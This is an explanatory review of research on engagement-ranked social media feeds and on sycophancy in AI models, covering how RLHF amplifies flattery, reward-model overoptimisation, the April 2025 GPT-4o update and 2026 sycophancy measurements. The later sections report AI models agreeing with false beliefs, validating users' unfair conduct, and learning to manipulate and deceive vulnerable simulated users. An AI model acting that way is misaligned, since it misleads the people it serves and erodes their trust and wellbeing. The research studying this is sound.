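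People who deactivated Facebook spent more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. They reported slightly higher wellbeing on average. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook much less. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, the amount people wanted to be paid to deactivate fell by 14% after the four weeks.

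That fall suggests that people somewhat overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. But the price was still most of what it had been. In an earlier abstract, Allcott and colleagues concluded that Facebook still generated substantial benefits for its users by this measure. Defenders of social media can fairly point to both the small effect on wellbeing and the large sums.

The two measures needn't conflict. Someone may stay on Facebook to follow the news or keep in touch with a cousin, and accept being slightly less happy. In that case, Facebook was mildly bad for the average user on a hedonist theory, but may well have been good for them on a desire theory. A high price can also come from habit, which makes giving something up unpleasant whether or not it is worth having.

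Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for habit directly in *Digital Addiction*. According to a June 2026 Brookings summary, also titled *Digital addiction*, the experiment ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults and covered six platforms. The researchers temporarily paid people to cut down, and the reduction lasted after the payments stopped, which is a sign of habit. Letting people set limits on their own future screen time also reduced use substantially, although someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to set them.

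Using these results and an economic model, the researchers estimate that digital addiction accounts for about a third of social media use. In the worked example, if a third of a session were unwanted, the user would scroll through 7.5 items instead of five and lose a quarter of the session's value. A platform can therefore waste a lot of its users' time and still be well worth using. The comparison between the experiment and the worked example is rough, because the experiment's estimate depends on a model of habit and self-control.

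Allcott and colleagues also found evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so users are no longer guaranteed to quit before the platform harms them. In the example, a user who thinks p is 0.8 when it is really 0.95 expects to gain 6 from each session, so they keep coming back, but they lose 9 per session on average.

### Wishing the platform away

Users who leave a platform can also lose something unrelated to its content. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this with more than 1,000 American college students, using a payment procedure in which people do best by stating their true price. They ran the procedure for TikTok in July 2023 and for Instagram in the following two months.

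The researchers first asked students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much students would want if all the other participating students at their university were deactivating too. Finally, they asked whether students would want to be paid, or would themselves pay, to have everyone's account deactivated, including their own.

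| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average price for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average price if the others are quitting too | $39 | $37 |
| Average value of the platform to users, judged by the choice about everyone | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share of users for whom that value is negative | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user would thus want $55 to leave on their own, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave together. The difference comes from being off TikTok while others stay on it, which by the paper's accounting is about $79 worse for the average user than nobody using it. When the researchers asked people why they still used the platforms, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

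Students may have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, since it required recruiting two-thirds of the students at their university. On average they put the chance at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. People might also like the idea of a world with fewer apps, so the researchers repeated the procedure with navigation and maps apps. People valued these positively even when the choice applied to everyone.

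This is a strong reply to the argument from large sums, because the $55 includes compensation for the harm of being left out, which the platform itself creates. But it is also an alternative to the explanation that people choose badly. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people with perfect self-control and accurate expectations could still end up in such a trap. Users of a purely chronological Instagram could too. Each student makes the best choice available given what everyone else does, but would rather have different options.

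The trap also lets companies increase use without improving the product, by making life worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones showing texts from other phones in green bubbles, which carry a stigma among some teenagers. The bubbles could raise sales even if nobody likes the iPhone any better.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Deactivating an account removes friends and groups along with the ranking, so it can't isolate the ranking's effect. Milli and colleagues studied the ranking itself in February 2023. They recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data interface to collect the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

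The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome, as rated by the users | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
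| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people had spent more time on the platform when tweets were ranked by engagement. Users in the audit preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but only very slightly. They liked the political tweets chosen by the engagement ranking less than those in the chronological feed, and the engagement-ranked ones were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

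Milli and colleagues simulated an obvious remedy, which is to rank by what people say they want. From the 20 or so tweets each user had rated, they kept the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Users also saw fewer tweets from people they disagreed with, and their feelings about the two sides were not significantly better than with the engagement feed.

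The stated preferences were not especially high-minded, since people disliked hostility when it was aimed at them. Users could only answer yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied, and the researchers at first broke the ties at random. When they instead ranked the less hostile of the tied tweets higher, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more from their own side. That improvement came from the researchers' judgment about what a good feed contains, since the users had rated the tied tweets equally.

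This audit has limits. More than half of the participants were under 35, more than half were Democrats, and all rated tweets in a survey instead of scrolling past them. The researchers could re-rank only about 20 tweets, around half of which the engagement ranking had picked. A larger pool might contain polite posts from the other side, which users might welcome.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a more favourable result in late 2023. In the study, 243 users spent a week with only the algorithmic timeline and a week with only the chronological one, in random order. The algorithmic timeline showed less news, but the news came from less extreme and slightly more reliable sources, and was less aligned with the user's own politics. Users' opinions of the platform hardly changed. The two audits are compatible because Wang and colleagues assessed the outlets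 behind news links, while Milli and colleagues asked about the tone of all tweets, and a feed can link to fewer extreme outlets while still containing more angry tweets.

It is also unclear whether a few angry tweets have lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues that compared rankings on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how users felt about the other political side.

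### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built two recommendation systems that differed only in whether they targeted users' actual or ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then used the answers to train models to predict both preferences for new users.

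In the main experiment, 6,488 people reacted to 42 of the articles. Each then received a recommendation from the remaining ten, chosen to best match their actual preferences, to best match their ideal preferences, or at random. The researchers compared the two personalised systems among the 2,504 people for whom the systems chose different articles. The actual-preference system was more likely to suggest a salacious paternity scandal, for example, and the ideal-preference system to suggest personal finance tips.

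| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the article they were given, whatever they had chosen, so the later ratings include those of people who were not keen on it. People given the ideal-preference article were also willing to pay about 19% more per month for the service.

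The paper's title claims that users were better off, which is true if the standard is their own considered judgment. A hedonist could cite the second row to argue the opposite, because users enjoyed the scandal more than the finance tips. Users may also have said the finance tips made them better off because that is the respectable answer. One article is not enough to show whether the advice improved anyone's finances.

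Both systems did better than picking an article at random on every measure, including whether people felt better off. People therefore gain something from being shown the article they are most likely to click, though less than they could have.

### News preferences in 2026

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with those sources more.

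Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 had a gap, which the researchers defined as engaging with a low-quality kind of post but then giving that kind one coin or none. This definition is easy to meet, since ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to only 1.25 each. The researchers dropped the four people without a gap and interviewed 20 of the other 34, so the interviews can't show how common the gap is.

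In Kim and colleagues' study, interviewees designed a feed for an invented person. The sources they chose were more trustworthy than those a feed ranked by total engagement would have shown, and the mix of political views was about as wide. This is more encouraging than Milli and colleagues' Twitter result, but the task was quite different, because the interviewees were choosing for somebody else with an interviewer listening, while the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves.

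Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, studied how people used a mobile news app over the first six months of 2026. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but randomly swapping the users' lists of interests would still have produced a match for 62%. When Park compared each user's stated interests with their three most-clicked categories, only about 23% of the categories on either list were on both.

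The evidence doesn't support blaming the recommendations for this mismatch. Where a comparison was possible, only about 11% of clicks were on articles in that day's recommended list, and around two-thirds of all clicks came through headline sections. People's interests may also vary more from day to day than a profile can record. Park makes no claim about what caused the mismatch.

### Advertising or a bad measure

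Platforms that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, whether or not those people benefit. This is the simplest explanation for a feed that wastes its users' time, and it doesn't require the platform to misunderstand them. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave profit out of their model to show that the problem would remain without it. Even a charity that offered a browser plug-in to re-rank people's feeds would have to rely on their clicks, and could misunderstand them in the same way.

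None of these experiments separates the two explanations, since both predict long sessions that users regret. The explanations point to different remedies. If advertising is the cause, a subscription service should do much better. If the cause is that platforms judge people's wishes by their behaviour, a subscription service that ranks by time spent would have the same problem until it measured something else. Both causes probably contribute, and a company that profits from long sessions has little reason to look for a better measure.

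### Did stronger ranking widen the gap?

There is good evidence that what people click on differs from what they say they want, and that some people use social media more than they would like. This shows that a gap exists, but not that optimisation widened it. Most of the studies measured people at a single level of optimisation, or compared people with and without access to a platform. A gap can also exist without engagement ranking, since people can overuse a chronological feed, and they bought gossip magazines long before anyone ranked posts by clicks.

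Two of the experiments come closer to testing the effect of ranking, because they include a condition without it. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, the random article involved no selection, while the actual-preference system picked the article with the highest predicted appeal out of ten. Picking the best of ten is light optimisation, and people felt better off with it than with the random article. This result fits the mildest version of the claim, in which what is good for people increases, but by less than it might have.

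Twitter's ranking selected from far more than ten tweets. Across all tweets, Milli and colleagues again found a rise in how much users said they wanted the tweets they saw, though a very small one. For political tweets, this measure fell below its level in a feed with no engagement ranking. This is the best evidence here of a real reversal, but it covers one kind of content on one platform and uses stated preferences as the measure of good. It also doesn't show where the reversal began, because the audit had only two levels of pressure.

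A better test would randomly assign users to one of several levels of weight on predicted engagement for some months and regularly ask them how they felt about their time on the platform. Companies that already run many experiments could do this. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether the changes that raise engagement also tend to raise satisfaction in surveys.

Even that test could underestimate the effect of ranking, because ranking also changes the chronological feeds used for comparison. Milli and colleagues note that people who post learn what gets attention and produce more of it, and that users follow accounts the ranking has shown them. By February 2023, the chronological tweets in their audit may already have been angrier than if Twitter had never ranked by engagement.

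## How does training on human ratings amplify flattery?

Outside researchers can't change how a feed ranks content, but they can control how strongly an AI assistant is optimised, because they need only a language model and a reward model. Many have used this to study sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and training then amplifies it.

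### How much raters favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters favour flattery, using 15,000 pairs of answers from the AI company Anthropic's human comparison data. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

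Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers usually preferred an explained correction to an answer that agreed with the misconception, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was tough because each agreeing answer was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

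Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might favour agreement. Agreement feels supportive even to raters who do not share the user's belief, and some raters do share it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They offer this as a conjecture and do not test it.

### From a preference to a reward gap

Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. An assistant can agree or correct them. Most reward models assume that a rater who sees one answer of each kind picks the agreeing one with probability

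P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)),

where r₁ is the reward for the agreeing answer and r₀ the reward for the correction. If raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the reward gap r₁ − r₀ is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

There are many possible agreeing answers and many possible corrections. Shapira and colleagues pair each agreeing answer with each correction, calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, and average these across all pairs. They prove that this average equals the gap in mean reward between the two kinds of answer, provided that raters' choices fit the model and the data are unlimited.

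Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still earn less reward on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other tenth are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of comparisons. But their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.1, so corrections earn slightly more reward on average.

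### What optimisation does to the gap

Shapira and colleagues define β as the inverse of the weight on RLHF's KL penalty, so a larger β here means stronger optimisation. The model that scores highest on the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward.

Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Their first theorem gives the change in how often the model agrees:

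(agreement after training) − (agreement before) = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)].

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and E is the average. Both are computed over the starting model's answers. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than its corrections do.

Now suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief, and agreement earns 0.2 more reward than correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β). The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With β = 10 the multiplier is about 7.4, which raises the odds to about 3.2, or a 76% chance of agreement. The last column shows what happens if correction earns 0.2 more instead.

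| Pressure β | Agreement, if agreement earns more | Agreement, if correction earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

A 55–45 preference among raters has become a 96–4 split in the model's answers. The shift from 30% to 96% flattering answers has a KL divergence of only about 1, roughly that of best-of-6 sampling, so it does not take extreme optimisation. Equally strong pressure in the other direction almost eliminates the flattery. These figures hold if all answers of the same kind, flattering or not, earn the same reward, or if rewards vary by the same pattern within each kind.

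Under light pressure, the change is roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (gap in mean reward),

where p is the starting rate of agreement. With β = 1 this gives 0.042, close to the exact rise of about four percentage points. The mean gap therefore determines the direction at first.

Under strong optimisation, the highest rewards matter more than the mean. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while 1% of corrections earn 2 and the rest earn 0. If 30% of answers agree at first, that share rises to 67% at β = 2 but falls to 0.2% at β = 10, because the model learns to give the few excellent corrections. If a few flattering answers earned the highest rewards instead, strong optimisation could increase flattery.

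The factor p(1 − p) means that training has little to amplify if a model almost never agrees with false beliefs. But when the pressure is high, the starting rate has to be very low for this to hold. With a gap of 0.2, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time reaches about 7% at β = 10 and 36% at β = 20.

Shapira and colleagues derive a similar result for best-of-N sampling. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Then

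(agreement with best-of-N) − (agreement before) = N × Cov(A, U^(N − 1)).

As N grows, U^(N − 1) becomes tiny for all but the top-scoring answers, so the outcome depends on which kind of answer is more common at the top. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, four draws would raise agreement from 30% to 76%, however small the gap in scores. If scores within each kind instead followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.2 between the average scores would raise agreement to only about 45%, even with 1,000 draws.

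### Do reward models favour agreement?

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval, a test set released by Sharma and colleagues. In each question, the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For every question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them all with publicly available reward models.

Agreeing answers had a higher average score than corrections on about 30–40% of the questions, and the share was similar for three reward models of quite different sizes. On the other 60–70%, corrections scored at least as high. An average over all questions could hide the problem, because optimisation acts on each question separately.

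They then tried best-of-N sampling with a different language model. As N grew, the model agreed with users more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on questions where correction had scored higher. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning.

Shapira and colleagues used the same reward model to measure the gap and to pick the answers, so some relationship was almost guaranteed. But they measured the gap on one model's answers and picked from another's, which makes the result more informative. They also gave a model different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging tone. Some questions are also odd tests of a false belief, such as one asking for the assistant's favourite colour.

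Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects in 2023. When they used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant adopted users' wrong answers less often. But during reinforcement learning, it became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. These results would be expected if the gap favours agreement in some situations and correction in others.

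Choosing answers with a reward model can reduce flattery but still leave more than necessary. In another test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by the Claude 2 reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

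### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They look for the smallest change to the trained model that keeps it from agreeing more often than the starting model did. The penalty that achieves this is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among its corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the worked example λ is 0.2 at every level of pressure, which cancels the gap and holds agreement at 30%. The correction stops training from adding flattery, but it does not remove what was there at the start.

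Developers would need to know during training which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. Training also favours agreeing answers that the detector misses. Suppose it misses one in ten, perhaps the most subtly worded, and these keep their advantage of 0.2. At β = 20, the trained model would still agree about 73% of the time, mostly through answers the detector misses.

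Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty of this kind, subtracting an agreement signal from the reward, reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira's team has not tested whether their own minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than cruder penalties do.

### When the reward model is the problem

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a reward model mispredicts its raters' judgments. They trained smaller reward models on the judgments of a large "gold-standard" reward model, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one.

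The large model's score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers found that this score, their measure of true quality, closely followed

best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d),

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The term with a is the early gain and the term with b is the loss that eventually overtakes it. They chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

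With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. Quality would not fall back to its starting level until about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger divergences, because each training step builds on the last.

Larger reward models and more comparison data raised quality and reduced over-optimisation. The KL penalty only ended training earlier on the same curve, much as stopping by hand would, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. If the reward model's errors had been independent and normally distributed, quality would have kept rising, so something else must have caused the fall in quality.

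Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for a bias towards longer answers did not solve the problem.

These curves show a real reversal, but flattery did not cause it. With more data, a reward model matches the judgments of its raters more closely. Shapira and colleagues assume a perfect match, and flattery still grows because the raters favour it. If the large reward model in the OpenAI experiment had given flattery higher scores, more flattery would have appeared on the curves as higher quality.

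### Users as raters

Companies can also train on feedback from the people who use their products. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this with simulated users who gave something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

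The formula from Shapira and colleagues helps explain this, because it applies to each conversation separately. If something in a conversation shows that the user will reward manipulation, the gap is positive there, and training can increase manipulation in that conversation without affecting others. This would be easy to miss, because if about 2% of users were vulnerable, a model that manipulated 96% of them and 1% of the rest would manipulate only about 3% of users overall.

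The researchers designed the simulated users in this experiment, so the results show what training can find when such users exist, but not how many real people are like them. A few months later, OpenAI had trouble with feedback from real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

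In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable". It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the memory feature sometimes made the problem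 worse.

A small change in how rewards are weighted can have a large effect on how often a model agrees with users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward is 0.3 higher for correction than for agreement, while users' ratings are 0.5 higher for agreement. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the combined reward is 0.06 higher for correction. At 45%, it is 0.06 higher for agreement. At β = 20, a model that started at 30% agreement would end at about 11% in the first case and 59% in the second.

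Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the new model felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the positive response from users. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would add such tests and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

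The trial could not have caught this kind of mistake, because it used much the same measure as the training. A model that wins approval by flattering people will also do well when a company asks whether people like it. The testers instead judged whether the model behaved as it should.

The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' paper, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account includes measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, or a comparison with the same update without the thumbs data.

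### Is RLHF where flattery begins?

Flattery also has sources other than training on ratings. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this in more detail on 13 versions of openly available models. These versions included base models, which have only learned to predict text, and later versions of the same models. Most developers first fine-tune a base model on example answers, then train it on preferences.

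Yao and colleagues distinguish two behaviours. The first is moving towards a wrong answer that the user includes in the question. Every base model already did this, and moved further if the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. Later training mostly kept this ordering.

In the second, the model answers correctly and the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. After further training, every model gave in more often than its base version, even when both had been equally sure of the answer. The increase began with training on example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then made the Tülu 3 models give in less often, while the OLMo 2 models gave in more often after every stage.

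The three-step account can therefore explain only part of the problem. Raters' preferences can amplify flattery, but models learn some of it from ordinary text and more from example answers. The contrast between the two families fits the theory, under which preference training can increase or reduce flattery, but Yao and colleagues did not measure the reward gaps needed to test that explanation.

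They also show that a common measure of sycophancy, how often a model changes its answer, can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion shifts its preference by more than the original answer's lead. Later training made these leads two to twenty times larger. A model can therefore change its answer less often while giving the user's suggestion just as much weight, and it will be equally hard to correct when it is wrong. Most of the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (a measure of size), and all answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so the largest current assistants may behave differently.

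### How sycophantic are models in 2026?

Flattery has fallen sharply on the older factual tests. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small trial of SycophancyEval on newer models, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no sycophancy on any type of question, and GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed very little. These results are not strictly comparable, since the questions and scoring differed. Developers have also had the test since 2023 and may have trained their models to do well on it.

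The same paper found much more flattery on social questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it validated the user in 80% of its answers to open-ended questions, compared with 30% for human respondents. But the sample was only ten questions.

Models differ widely in how often they reverse their stance on a topic. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models and found rates of 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 55.7% for Mistral 7B, an older and much smaller model. All eight closed models, which cannot be downloaded, had rates of 17.5% or less.

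Among the 12 models with a score on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, those with higher scores were less sycophantic. LMArena scores measure approval, but the models differ in size, age and training, so training for approval could still increase flattery. A more capable model can win votes by being more useful and still flatter people more than it would have if it had been trained less heavily on ratings.

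Comparisons over time show less improvement than the old tests suggest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured how far models side with users who are making a decision. Every model gave more reasons for the user's view than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, and sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave three successive generations of Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, where higher is worse. The middle generation was slightly worse than the other two, and the newest was no better than the oldest.

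Pressure from the user still affects models' answers. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four models about a measure in dementia care that risked deceiving patients, in wording that ranged from neutral to strong social pressure to approve, and scored the answers against seven quality criteria.

| Model | Score with neutral wording (out of 7) | Score under the strongest pressure |
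|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 0.2 |

These studies measure different things, which probably explains much of their disagreement. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy, and found that researchers had not checked whether people perceive the same answers as sycophantic. The best current models seem much less likely than those of 2023 to abandon a correct fact because a user objects, but there is no comparable evidence that they have become less likely to side with users about the users' own plans and conduct. Raters can look up a fact, but they can't look up whether someone should quit their job or was unfair to their sister, so developers will find that kind of flattery harder to train away.

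## Are people worse off with the AI behaviour they rate highly?

People may rate flattering answers highly without being harmed by them. Someone who asks whether they were unfair to their sister may only need reassurance, and an assistant that provides it may deserve its high rating. To find out whether such answers do harm, researchers have to record both how people rate an AI model and how they fare afterwards, or at least what they do next. Several teams have done this since 2025.

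### Advice after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who behaved badly. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported two of these experiments in a preprint with the same title. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had blamed them, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI model whose replies either approved or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how much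 higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales when the AI approved than when it disapproved.

| | Imagined quarrel (first experiment) | Imagined quarrel (second experiment) | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to come back for more advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

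Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. A warmer tone did not change how much the replies influenced people. People who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

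A system that chose between these two replies by their ratings would pick the one that leaves people less willing to apologise. If mending the relationship is good for them, the ratings rank this pair wrongly. Stronger optimisation can make people worse off only if such pairs exist, but even ratings with a 0.9 correlation with what is good for people get some pairs wrong. The experiments therefore show an error in the ratings, but not whether people's wellbeing keeps rising, levels off or falls as optimisation gets stronger.

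It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not include neutral replies for comparison, because people often took them as approval. The disapproving replies may have made people more apologetic than they would have been without any advice. In the third experiment, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, and according to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Participants who were right to act as they did may be no better off for apologising.

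### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial that included a neutral AI. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. People with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose personal topics where uncritical approval could do some damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They ran the neutral version's answers through a second step that removed any validating language.

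People felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one, found it more helpful, felt better after using it and were more inclined to follow its advice. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to carry on with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

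The higher ratings did not come with better outcomes. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic version felt no more understood by other people than users of the neutral version. They were no more humble about their opinions, spent no more time with others and had no better emotional wellbeing. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

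Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judge their friends against the AI. Users of the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this narrow gap statistically explained about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as their friends and family.

This is weak evidence of harm. The difference in satisfaction is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. They compared the sycophantic version with the neutral one, so the difference may also have arisen because neutral conversations raised satisfaction while sycophantic ones left it unchanged. The other results fit the middle version of the claim, in which people approve more but are no better off.

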